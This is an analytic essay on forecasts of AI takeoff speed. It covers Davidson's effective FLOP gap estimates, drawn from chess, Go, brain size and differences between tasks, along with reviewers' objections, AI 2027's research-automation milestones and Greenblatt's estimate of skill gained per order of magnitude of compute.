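None of these chess figures is an effective FLOP gap. Programmers hand-coded most of the chess knowledge in traditional engines, so there was little training compute to measure. To compare chess with Go, forecasters need to know how much training compute can replace a given amount of compute used during play.

In Hex, Jones found that a program with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the play compute. At that rate, the 2.9 to 3.5 OOMs of play compute between a professional and a champion in chess are equivalent to 2.5 to 3 OOMs of training compute. The seven OOMs for a beginner would be equivalent to about six, but Jones varied search only between one and 512 positions per move, or 2.7 OOMs, so this second conversion extrapolates far beyond the data.

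The same rate suggests roughly how much AlphaGo Zero's search may have contributed. Wu says AlphaZero used 800 search steps per move in training. If the trade-off in Go were the same as in Hex, a program that gave up all 800 steps would need about 2.5 OOMs more training compute to be equally strong. That is more than Davidson's estimate for the whole range from advanced amateur to champion.

Chess programs can now play at a very high level without search. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to choose moves without looking ahead. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. That rating isn't directly comparable to Kasparov's, which comes from a different pool of players and a slower form of chess.

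However, as *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out, Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to imitate an existing program that does search. The search took place while they were preparing the training data, so counting only the compute used to adjust the network would underestimate what it takes to reach this level from scratch. The result also covers only one level of play, so calculating a gap would require a comparable network at amateur level.

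### Why the two games give different answers

Going from a professional-level player to the champion takes about three OOMs of play compute in chess and one or two OOMs of training compute in Go. Most of this difference probably comes from what researchers measured. When Thompson and colleagues compared Go programs over time, as they had done for chess, ten times as much computing power went with 246 more points, almost the same as in chess. At that rate, an intermediate Go amateur would be more than 11 OOMs below the champion. The gap of one or two OOMs appears only when researchers follow a program that learns with modern methods from start to finish.

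Possible positions also multiply faster in Go than in chess, with more than 130,000 after each player has made one move, compared with 400. Looking ahead therefore helps much less in Go until a program has learned which moves to ignore. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times (3.9 OOMs) as much computing power to beat Lee as Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. This estimate compares only champion-level play. The compute gap between amateur-level and champion-level play could still be the same in both games, if amateur-level play also took 7,500 times as much compute in Go.

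The Elo range is also wider in Go, where an intermediate amateur is 2,800 points below the champion. An average chess player is about 1,400 points below the chess champion. Part of this difference may come from how "intermediate" and "average" are defined. Frequent draws also reduce rating differences in chess.

Improvements in training also don't necessarily carry over from one game to the other. KataGo saves compute by playing many of its practice moves with little search, which lets it finish more games and learn more about who wins. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the best division of compute may be different in chess, where a program may benefit more from examining more positions carefully. Even a well-measured gap for Go would therefore be an uncertain guide to the gap for chess, even though chess is about as similar a task as anyone could choose.

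### A single goal and self-made data

Go and chess have exact rules and one goal. A computer can play practice games without a person or a laboratory and determine who won each one. KataGo played 4.2 million games during its 19-day training run. A program that learns by playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its practice keeps getting harder as it improves, even after it passes the best human player.

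Nobody has to collect this data, but generating it takes compute. Neumann and Gros left the compute used to update their networks out of their figures because generating the practice games took far more. In games, compute can therefore supply both the data and the learning, so it is a fairly complete measure of the gap. In medicine or management, a better system may need examples that come from patients or from years of business decisions. A developer with ten times as much compute does not automatically get ten times as many of those examples.

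Even in Go, limited feedback slows learning. A program trained only on whether it won gets no direct information about which of its many moves were responsible. Wu trained KataGo to also predict which player would own each point of the board at the end. This gave it feedback on where its predictions were wrong, and it learned noticeably faster. Such feedback is easy to get in Go because the final board shows who owns each point. A manager whose project fails seldom learns so clearly where the mistake was.

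These advantages probably reduce the compute needed for champion-level systems by a larger factor than for amateur-level systems, which makes the gap smaller than it would be without them. A system can easily learn to perform weakly from common examples and rough feedback, but to come close to the best people it needs examples that few people can provide and feedback precise enough to distinguish a good decision from a slightly better one. For a task without such examples or feedback, an estimate of one or two OOMs from strong amateur to champion is more likely to be too low than too high.

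## From one skill to every task, and from compute to years

A Go program that improves from strong amateur to champion has crossed the human range in one skill, but takeoff time depends on all skills. Suppose AI always takes one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute to go from weak to expert, but becomes an expert bookkeeper at 10^31 FLOP and an expert physicist at 10^35. Someone who studied either task alone would measure one OOM, although the two tasks are four OOMs apart. To extend a result from one domain to all cognitive work, a forecaster also has to estimate how much tasks differ in difficulty for AI.

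### Why AI is better at some tasks than others

Several of the reasons in the *Takeoff speeds report* concern training. Some tasks resemble the text prediction used to train language models, and some have plenty of recordings of people doing them well. A robot that learns in simulation has neither advantage and must also cope with a physical world that differs from the simulated one. Developers also build specialised systems for only some tasks.

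Other reasons concern the work itself. Computers memorise large amounts of information easily and never get bored, which helps more in some jobs than in others. When checking an answer is much easier than finding one, a developer can have a model produce many answers and keep the best. Tasks also differ in how reliable a system must be, since a mistake in a draft email does little harm but a mistake while driving can kill someone.

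Tasks also differ in horizon length, which Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast defines as how much data a model must process, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a model that runs a company might have to work for months before anyone could judge its decisions. Training takes more compute when the horizon is longer, because the model must process more data for each piece of feedback.

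If a system could do some paid work with a one-second horizon and AGI needed a one-year horizon, the gap would be about 7.5 OOMs, because a year has some 30 million seconds. Davidson expects a smaller difference, perhaps from ten seconds to a month, which is still about five OOMs. He gives this argument little weight because he doubts that horizon length is a useful concept and doesn't know how much it would differ between the two systems.

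### How far apart the tasks are

For a more direct estimate, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's work on language models. Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a range of tests to estimate how much training compute each test would take. When he extended the scores in straight lines, they reached 90% on the first test about four OOMs before the last. With S-shaped curves, the gap was about five OOMs. He left out the test on which existing models did worst from both extrapolations, so the full spread was probably wider.

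Davidson adjusts this figure three times. He drops a text-completion test that is almost the same as the models' training task, which leaves about four OOMs. He subtracts another OOM because the Chinchilla rule balances model size and data better, so developers get the same improvement from less compute. He then adds two OOMs, as a guess, because paid work varies much more than the tests, which researchers choose to be neither trivial nor hopeless for current models. The result is five OOMs.

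Finnveden's spread also runs from the first test to the last, whereas the effective FLOP gap starts only when AI can do 20% of tasks. If the tests were evenly spaced, leaving out the first fifth would reduce four OOMs to 3.2. A score of 90% on a test of reading or reasoning also doesn't mean a model could do anyone's job.

Some tasks may need a kind of training that takes much more compute. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had 139 million parameters and OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million, but AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 only 10^19. AlphaStar learned largely by trial and error, which gives noisier feedback than predicting text. If some paid work needs training like AlphaStar's and other work needs only training like GPT-1's, that difference alone could make the gap exceed four OOMs. But part of the difference comes from AlphaStar's longer horizon, so adding this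 estimate to the one from horizon length would count that part twice.

Davidson also compares successive language models. By his estimate, GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2, and people who used both could judge how much better it was. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of language-based work would need two more improvements of that size to do all of it, or five OOMs in total (four after the Chinchilla adjustment). He calls this extremely rough, and he has no measurement of how much paid work either model could do.

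### Why partial automation may start late

All of these estimates assume that employers can use AI for a fifth of the work soon after it can do that fifth. But a person giving a presentation has to research the topic, plan the talk, write it, check it and deliver it. An AI that can write the talk only from a carefully formatted plan saves little time if someone has to prepare that plan. Employers might therefore get little value from AI until it can do most of a job, and by then it would be close to doing all of it.

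A toy model in the *Takeoff speeds report* makes this concrete. There are 100 small tasks, and each job needs 90 of them. AI masters the tasks one by one in random order. Employers can use it for part of a job only when it can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks. Since each job needs nine-tenths of all tasks, that point comes, on average, when:

0.9 × tasks mastered = 80

tasks mastered ≈ 89

Partial automation thus begins when AI has mastered about 89% of the small tasks. All jobs reach this point at nearly the same time. Once AI has mastered 90 tasks, at most ten of them are irrelevant to any given job, so AI can do at least 80 of the tasks that job needs. Complete automation follows soon afterwards, but most jobs reach it only when AI masters the last task. When AI has mastered 99 tasks, about nine jobs in ten still need the missing one.

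Partial automation starts late because the model assumes that employers can't use AI until it can do 80 of a job's 90 tasks. If they could use AI once it did half of a job, partial automation would begin when AI could do about 50 of the 100 tasks. Jobs start being automated at about the same time because they share most of their tasks. If each job needed only ten of the 100 tasks and employers could begin using AI when it could do nine of them, the average job would start when AI could do about 83 of the 100 tasks, but some jobs would start far earlier than others.

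The toy model also counts tasks rather than compute. If the last 11 tasks are much harder for machines than the first 89, AI could need several orders of magnitude more compute to master them, and the gap would be wide even though partial automation started late. Davidson concludes only that obstacles to partial automation make the gap smaller, perhaps much smaller, and gives no figure.

Some evidence supports the existence of these obstacles. Davidson cites a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, that few could be fully automated, and that employers usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. Davidson's definition of "readily" strengthens the effect, because it counts only changes that an organisation could make within a year. If takeoff lasted many decades, employers would have time to reorganise work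 around partly capable AI, but his estimates of its length are mostly under 20 years.

An external reviewer of the report objects to this treatment in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. A delay in putting AI to use shortens the measured takeoff, just as a smaller gap does, but the course of events may be completely different. For example, research software can improve at an ever faster rate only if the delay between each improvement and its use keeps shrinking towards zero. Replacing the delay with a smaller gap implicitly assumes that the delay shrinks in this way. The reviewer would prefer to model the delays explicitly.

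### How Davidson reaches four orders of magnitude

Davidson rates each kind of evidence from 1 to 5 according to how much he relies on it.

| Evidence | What he infers about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | Lower the upper limit | 3 |
| Horizon length | Over 5 OOMs | 2, or more if AGI needs a great deal of compute |
| Differences between domains | Over 3 OOMs, best guess 5, and 8 is plausible | 4 |
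| Progress within one domain | Over 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, and 1 is plausible | 2 |
| Brain size among people | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, and 0.5 is plausible | 3 |
| Obstacles to partial automation | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

His overall best guess is four OOMs, and he wouldn't be surprised by one or eight. He doesn't give a formula for combining the rows, but a weighted average comes close to his answer. If horizon length is 5 OOMs, the two rows on domains are 5 each, animal brains are 3 and human brains are 2.5, the average is 4.2. The obstacles to partial automation would then lower it somewhat.

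The two rows that compare brains lower the average estimate by about 0.8 OOMs, a factor of more than six in compute. The average is 5.0 OOMs without them and 2.7 OOMs with only those two. Davidson similarly argues that a gap much above five OOMs would be hard to reconcile with how IQ varies with brain size, and that a gap below two would be hard to reconcile with AI's uneven strengths and how it improves with compute.

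Go has less influence on the result. Davidson estimated about one OOM from the game, but the row for progress within one domain also includes a figure of four OOMs from language models. He then raised the whole row to five because mastering one domain is easier than mastering all of them. If he had used Go alone for that row and left it at one OOM, the average would have been 3.3.

The published summary leaves Go out of its list of evidence. In its case for a fast takeoff, Davidson calls the brain data the only evidence of how capabilities scale within the human range, although his full report includes the Go estimate. Taken by itself, the evidence from human ability suggests a gap of about one to three OOMs. One OOM is his figure from either Go or human brains before adjusting for uneven strengths, and three is the top of his range for human brains after that adjustment.

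Davidson's allowance for AI's uneven strengths is the whole subject of the table's row on differences between domains, and it also raises the estimates in the rows on progress within one domain and on human brains. The rows therefore agree partly because he applied the same judgement to each. If AI's strengths turned out to be less uneven than he thinks, several of the estimates would fall.

### The limits set by AGI and by existing AI

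If AGI needed only 10^30 FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the gap would be two to three OOMs. It could be at most three, because he thinks 10^27 FLOP is too little to automate 20% of tasks. If AGI needs 10^38 FLOP or more, his best guess rises to five or six OOMs, because there is room for a larger gap and he thinks it more likely that the hardest tasks need long horizons.

Davidson also estimates the compute needed for 20% of tasks by extrapolating AI's economic value. Market estimates of uncertain quality suggested that this value was doubling every two years, while the largest training runs grew by about one OOM over the same period. If the AI of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, or 1% of the value of cognitive work, reaching 20% would take a little over four doublings, and therefore a little over four OOMs more compute. Davidson's estimate is above 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is at most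 7.5 OOMs below the 10^36 FLOP for AGI, which may be the source of the 7.5 in his published summary.

Extending the same trend from 20% to 100% would take 2.3 more doublings, a gap of only 2.3 OOMs. Davidson doesn't extend it this far. Doing so would put AGI near 10^31 FLOP, far below his median requirement of 10^36, so either that requirement is too high or AI's value grows more slowly with compute near 100%.

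In his case for a slow takeoff, Davidson suggests using the gap to set a minimum for AGI's training compute, rather than using the training compute to set a maximum for the gap. If AI reaches 20% at 10^28 FLOP and the hardest tasks need five OOMs more, AGI needs 10^33 FLOP. Which inference is right depends on whether a forecaster knows more about AGI's training compute or about how tasks differ, and the evidence for both is weak.

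### Should the estimates be averaged?

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* describes the evidence for the gap as a serious problem. The reviewer argues that progress within one domain is the wrong kind of evidence, because AI has passed the best people in some domains and has barely started in others. The range of human ability in Go can overstate the gap, because it includes players nobody would pay, or understate it, because it omits every task that is harder for AI than Go. The reviewer would drop most of this evidence and rely much more on differences between domains.

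The reviewer is more open to using IQ, because it covers many kinds of thinking and practice does little to raise it. Someone with an IQ of 85 can earn money at some jobs, and more demanding jobs loosely require higher scores. But jobs vary in how hard they are for AI as well as for people, and AI has to cover both dimensions. Comparisons of brain size cover only difficulty for people, so the reviewer treats them as a lower bound on the gap, possibly a very loose one.

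If that is right, the human range gives only a lower bound on the gap. A lower bound of two OOMs is compatible with a gap of eight and gives no reason to prefer four to five. The reviewer would take the largest of the lower bounds instead of averaging them, and counts Finnveden's extrapolation as one of them. If the extra compute needed for training like AlphaStar's adds to the spread among language tasks, the gap could exceed eight OOMs, provided that the hardest of those tasks have economic value.

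The objection to averaging is sound if each estimate is a lower bound, but some of them may be too high. The brain calculation could overstate the gap if a larger model gains more from its size than a larger brain does. Obstacles to partial automation could also bring the 20% point closer to AGI than any comparison of abilities suggests. And when several estimates contain large errors, the highest is likely to be one with an upward error. These problems weaken the case for taking the maximum, but they don't make the brain estimates a good upper limit.

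Davidson partly anticipates the criticism by raising his estimates based on Go and brains to allow for AI's uneven strengths. The *Takeoff speeds report* also includes Moravec's landscape of human abilities, which the reviewer recommended, and gives more weight to differences between domains than to any other numerical estimate. It still gives a weight of 3 to the row on progress within one domain.

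The reviewer also doubts that the chimpanzee comparison applies to AI. A primate brain that grew to human size would probably overtake people at most tasks at about the same time, because its design is so similar to ours. AI has a different design and will probably become useful at some tasks long before others.

Another of the reviewer's points supports Davidson's lower estimates from human brains, which drop the square rule and so halve the gap. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* finds some evidence across species that larger brains learn from more data, but none among people. Animals with more neurons in the cortex take longer to learn that hidden objects still exist, but the relationship is looser than the reviewer suggests. By the review's own figures, people have about 65 times as many cortical neurons as cats but take only about 17 times as long to learn this.

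### More thinking time and better algorithms

A system can sometimes make up for less training by doing more computation when it is used. In one case Davidson cites, letting a model produce 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and then choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He expects that by the time developers can train AGI, they will have enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. He estimates that using those chips to do more computation per task could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, possibly more.

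If extra thinking time lowered only the requirement for AGI, a gap of four OOMs would shrink to between one and three. But developers could also use it to reach 20% of tasks with less training, which would lower both ends of the gap. Davidson left this option off in his standard settings. The reviewer thinks it should be on, because developers will almost certainly make this trade and the results are very sensitive to it.

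The reviewer also objects to multiplying hardware by software, as the definition of effective compute does. In a 2021 comparison of two designs for language models by Droppo and Elibol, the newer transformer design improved more steeply with compute than the older LSTM. The review converts their result into this relation, with both amounts of compute measured from the point where the two designs perform equally well:

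LSTM compute = (transformer compute)^1.18

An improvement of this kind helps more in larger training runs. A gap of 4 OOMs for an LSTM would be 3.4 OOMs for a transformer, and three such advances would reduce it to about 2.4. Developers would need much less additional hardware for the same gain in ability than a fixed multiplier implies. But this estimate rests on one comparison of two designs, and nobody knows how often such advances will occur.

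### From the gap to years

Davidson first converts the gap to years without counting any help from AI. Once governments and companies recognise what AI could be worth, a moment he calls the wake-up, the effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Later it grows by only 0.4, because developers can't keep raising the share of the world's AI chips that they use for one run. (He describes this share as tripling each year, but the growth rate he gives, 72%, is about a doubling, and only the doubling fits the total of 0.7.)

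Suppose the rising share of chips covers one OOM of a four-OOM gap. The other three must come from more spending on chips, better chips and better algorithms:

years = (4 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.5

Davidson rounds this to eight years. With a gap of two OOMs, only one OOM has to come from the slower sources, and he gets two to three years. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by about two-thirds. At the same speeds, a gap of one OOM takes about a year and a half, three OOMs take five years, and five OOMs take ten. Discarding the evidence from brains would raise a forecaster's estimate of the gap from about four OOMs to five, which would add roughly two and a half years.

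His Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI programmed, simulates investment in more detail and includes bottlenecks that the simple calculation omits. It estimates that crossing the same gap would take 12 years without help from AI. When partly capable AI takes over some of the work in the economy and in research, the estimate falls to five years.

To see why AI's help matters so much, suppose that it can do half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labour available for each remaining task. Output at least doubles. It can rise further because AI copies soon do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. With Davidson's preferred setting for this limit, the boost lies between two values:

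smallest boost = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

largest boost = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)^3

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest boost | Largest boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The same reasoning applies to research on chips and algorithms, so progress is much faster near the end of the gap than at the beginning. This simplified version leaves out machines and laboratories, which the full model includes as a further limit.

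Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the gap and the other inputs. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks. This ruled out many large gaps, because a large gap combined with a low requirement for AGI puts the 20% point below what existing systems had reached. The median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

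| Calculation | Gap in OOMs | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 4 | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 4 | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 4 | 5 |
| Median of the simulations | 3.3 (median) | 3 |

The smaller gap brings the median down from five years to about four. It falls to three because some simulations make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so research has already sped up by the time AI reaches 20% elsewhere. One simulation in ten gave less than 0.8 years and one in ten more than 12.5. (The summary's running text gives 11 for the second figure.)

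These results depend heavily on how hard AGI is to train. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, and 90% of simulations took less than about six years. His personal estimate has the same median as the main simulation but a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He widened the range because AI might improve in sudden jumps, and because companies will take time to develop it and put it to use.

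### What the gap does elsewhere in the model

The size of the gap also determines when the model has AI reach levels below 20% of tasks. The model's code divides the gap into seven equal units. AI reaches 50% of tasks four units below AGI, 20% of tasks seven units below, and 5% of tasks 9.5 units below. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP and the gap is four OOMs, AI reaches 5% at about 10^30.6 FLOP.

Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks, such as theoretical physics, need a thousand times more compute than that, but keeps the 20% point at 10^32. AGI moves to 10^39, the gap grows to seven OOMs, and the 5% point falls to 10^29.5. The compute needed to automate the easiest office work therefore falls by more than a factor of ten, only because the forecaster raised the estimate for the hardest tasks. Investment also surges about two and a half years sooner, because the wake-up happens at 6%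 of tasks. None of the evidence for the gap supports this link between the hardest tasks and the easiest.

In the model, if the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because partly capable AI arrives earlier and begins to help with research. That holds only if whatever widens the gap doesn't also reduce the help. For example, if the last tasks are hard because they depend on scarce data or slow experiments, the same obstacles could slow AI research, and AGI could arrive later even with a wide gap.

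### A takeoff of years after decades of game programs

A takeoff of three to five years seems hard to reconcile with the decades that programs took to go from beginner to champion at chess, Go and draughts. Davidson includes this record in his case for a slow takeoff but offers several ways to reconcile the two. Game programs mostly used older methods that improved more slowly than machine learning, investment in them grew less, and they did nothing to speed up research on their successors. They also went from the level of the weakest paid players to that of the best much faster than they went from beginner to champion.

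These answers explain part of the difference without changing the gap, but Davidson's other two suggestions would change it in opposite directions. The gap may be at the high end of his range, which would also mean that AGI takes a lot of compute. Or it may be narrower than the gap in games, either because AI improves especially fast within the human range or because partial automation is so difficult. He doesn't choose between them and calls the question very important for further work.

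### What compute may not buy

The calculation assumes that enough compute would have produced AGI with the methods of 2020. Trent Kannegieter disputes this in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, giving five reasons to expect slower progress. One that bears directly on the gap is the limited supply of good data. Much of what experts know isn't written down, lawsuits may restrict the use of existing text, and models trained on text from other models may get worse. A developer who needs examples of rare surgical decisions can't get them by buying more chips.

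His other reason is that models handled unfamiliar situations badly. For example, a model that had learned that Olaf Scholz was Germany's ninth chancellor might be unable to say who the ninth chancellor was. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that test whether a solver can work out a new rule from a few examples, the best program had scored 31% by November 2023, while people averaged 84%. Kannegieter expected such failures to keep people in charge of safety-critical work until researchers found new methods. If he is right, no amount of compute would close the gap with 2020 methods, so measuring the gap in OOMs is meaningless.

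Davidson replied that abstract reasoning might come with scale, and that AI-generated text could be better than random text from the internet. Kannegieter answered that synthetic data would have to match both the individual facts of the real world and how often different situations occur.

Later models have scored far above 31% on the original ARC puzzles, which weakens one of Kannegieter's main examples of a lasting obstacle. But this progress doesn't confirm Davidson's assumption, because developers changed training methods as well as using more compute.

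By contrast, Davidson's external reviewer suggests in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that a new method like chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, could carry AI quickly past the remaining obstacles. The reviewer therefore thought takeoff might come much sooner and go much faster than Davidson predicted. But if Davidson's model is broadly right, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did, because Davidson had probably underestimated the gap between partial and full automation. Davidson gave a probability of about 6% to a jump near the human range equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

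Kannegieter also questions how fast AI would cross the gap. Adding researchers to a field brings diminishing returns, since some duplicate each other's work and some have to wait for others. The model therefore raises research effort to a power, 0.7 by default, so doubling the effort multiplies yearly progress by 1.6. Kannegieter thinks the returns are much lower. With a power of 0.1, doubling the effort increases yearly progress by only 7%, and full automation arrives in 2045 instead of 2040.

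One reader replied that this penalty shouldn't apply to every kind of help from AI. If coding was half of the research cycle and AI writes all the code, the same researchers can work twice as fast without more people to coordinate. Another reader noted that copies of an AI, unlike human colleagues, can share what they learn almost instantly. How much AI speeds up research then depends on which kind of researcher it replaces and how well it does the job.

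## Human variation as a measure in forecasts of automated AI research

Davidson asked how much more compute it takes to go from AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. Some later forecasts focus on one occupation, AI research, because AI that could do it would speed up its own improvement. Language models help more with writing code than with choosing experiments, so these forecasts start from automated coding and estimate how much more AI must improve to automate research. That improvement has no natural unit, so the forecasters measure it against the differences among human researchers, even after AI has passed the best of them.

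### AI 2027's milestones

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which an AI company automates its own research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, the forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided the takeoff into steps between four milestones. They assumed that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stays fixed afterwards, so all further progress comes from better software.

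The forecasters first estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without AI, then how much AI at each milestone would speed up software progress.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only years to the next milestone | Calendar years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
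| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | 2,000 | – | – |

The first three milestones also require the AI to work 30 times as fast as the best person, with 30 copies running for each of the company's researchers. The last two columns give medians. The median for the whole takeoff is about one year.

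The speed-up rises exponentially between milestones. If it does so in proportion to the work completed, the conversion to calendar time is:

calendar years = human-only years × (1 ÷ first speed-up − 1 ÷ second speed-up) ÷ ln(second speed-up ÷ first speed-up)

For the second step, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln(10), or 0.3 years. For the last step, it gives 0.16 years. Both results match the published figures.

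The estimate of four years from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher is based on four cases. There is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or nearly one, because people are bad at guessing which skills machines will find hard. The missing skills might instead need new training environments, which would take about two years to build if they need no more compute than before (25%) and about five years if they need more (30%). The remaining 30% chance is that researchers would have to solve a scientific problem, such as how to make AI learn from less data, which would also take about five years.

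Kokotajlo and Lifland use game-playing AI to support their estimate for the scientific problem. They argue that such obstacles take years rather than decades to overcome, and say that the field went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a program that learns video games from very little play, in about a decade. (EfficientZero dates from 2021, so the interval was closer to six years.) This is a looser use of games than Davidson's. It shows how quickly researchers improved one family of methods, but AI research lacks the exact rules and automatic scoring that made those methods work.

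### The gap between a median and a top researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland use human variation in the second step, where they define a superintelligent AI researcher by the gap between the median and the best researcher at a leading AI company. The AI must exceed the best researcher by twice that gap on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the best researcher is worth three median ones, the AI must be worth nine of the best.

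To turn this definition into years, they assume that skill among the company's researchers is log-normal and that each doubling of all the research ever done multiplies the AI's skill by the same factor. A gap twice as wide then takes twice as many doublings. They put the research done by the time AI matches a median researcher at 10 years' worth, and suppose that people would need five more years to bring it up to the best researcher. Total research would grow from 10 to 15 years' worth, a factor of 1.5. The next step needs that factor twice:

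15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

This is the 19 years in the table. The answer depends heavily on the five years. If the first gap took one year, the next would take 2.3, and if it took ten years, the next would take 60. At 25 years, the top of their 80% range for the first gap, the next would take almost 400. With AI's help, 400 years of human work becomes about six. (The forecast gives an upper figure of 56 calendar years for this step, probably a misprint for 5.6, since its table of dates stops at 2034.)

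The five years are an adjustment of the four-year guess for the previous step, so differences among researchers define the target but provide no evidence of how long AI will take to reach it. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 11.5 human-only years and about one calendar year for the same step. Their calendar estimate is more than three times the 0.3 years in the table.

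The speed-up from better researchers has a little more evidence behind it. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, which is skill at choosing experiments and reading their results, it was 3.25 times. Research taste that exceeds the best researcher's by twice the gap between the median and the best multiplies progress by 3.25², or about 10, raising the speed-up from 25 to 250.

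The estimate of how much more top taste is worth than median taste comes from eight friends' guesses about a hypothetical company. That is weak evidence, but the estimate matters less than it seems to. If top taste were worth only twice as much as median taste, the speed-up would rise to 100 instead of 250, and the step would take about five months instead of three and a half. Doubling the first gap from five years to ten would lengthen the step to about 11 months.

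Davidson estimated the returns to software research mainly from how much less compute newer algorithms need to match older results. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better algorithms also reach levels that older ones never could. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best programs. The example shows that extra effort cannot close some gaps in ability, however much is added. This also counts against their own calculation, which converts every gap into years of research.

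### How many standard deviations an order of magnitude buys

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt quantifies the link between compute and variation in human ability. He wanted to know what AI would be like a year after it had taken over all the research at an AI company. His median estimate for software progress in that year is six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, a unit that doesn't translate into ability in any obvious way.

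He guesses that each order of magnitude (OOM) raises the AI's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of human skill within a profession, while also allowing three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. At that rate, six OOMs would bring 7.2 SDs of skill, more than 700 times as many copies and almost four times the speed, though developers could choose a different mixture of the three. An AI that started slightly below the best researcher would end about 6 SDs above that researcher.

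Most of the evidence for 1.2 comes from language models. Greenblatt compared GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 on exams with a known spread of human scores, and converted each model's percentile into standard deviations.

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, in SDs |
|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| SAT (university admission), reading and mathematics | 0.5 |
| GRE (graduate admission), quantitative | 1.0 |
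| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 |

The average is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the exams imply 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

Greenblatt's second comparison uses OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar ratio plausible between o1 and o1-preview. These figures again give about 1 SD per OOM.

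This comparison includes only the compute used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises problems and learns from whether its answers were right. Counting all training compute could change the result a great deal. If reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as the rest of training for o1-preview, 10% for o1 and 100% for o3, total compute would only have doubled (an increase of 0.3 OOMs) while skill rose by 2 SDs. That would be nearly 7 SDs per OOM, though only on the kinds of problem the models had practised.

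The evidence from brains and Go suggests faster gains than the evidence from language models. Greenblatt gets 2 to 6 SDs per OOM from the correlation between brain size and IQ, depending mostly on whether extra size has to be accompanied by extra training data. He gets 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero. One version of the program improved from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. He counts this as a gain of 1.9 SDs for a little under three times the compute.

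Over that stretch, the rating rose 1,600 Elo points for 2.7 times the compute. This is over 1,100 points per doubling, compared with the 300 to 700 Davidson used in his estimate from the same research. Greenblatt warns against relying on a single training run, and notes that a larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He also says the gain might be closer to 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude if the program had to play without search.

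He stays near the language-model figure because he expects automated research, at least at first, to continue the trend human researchers have produced so far. The brain comparison raises his estimate only somewhat. Weighting the evidence this way is reasonable for the next few orders of magnitude, since the exams and contests measure actual AI systems.

### Rank order near the top

Greenblatt also considers measuring progress by rank. Going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement, and so is going from 100th to tenth. On this model, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold. Once an AI matches the best human, a further tenfold improvement means matching the best person in the combined population of ten Earths.

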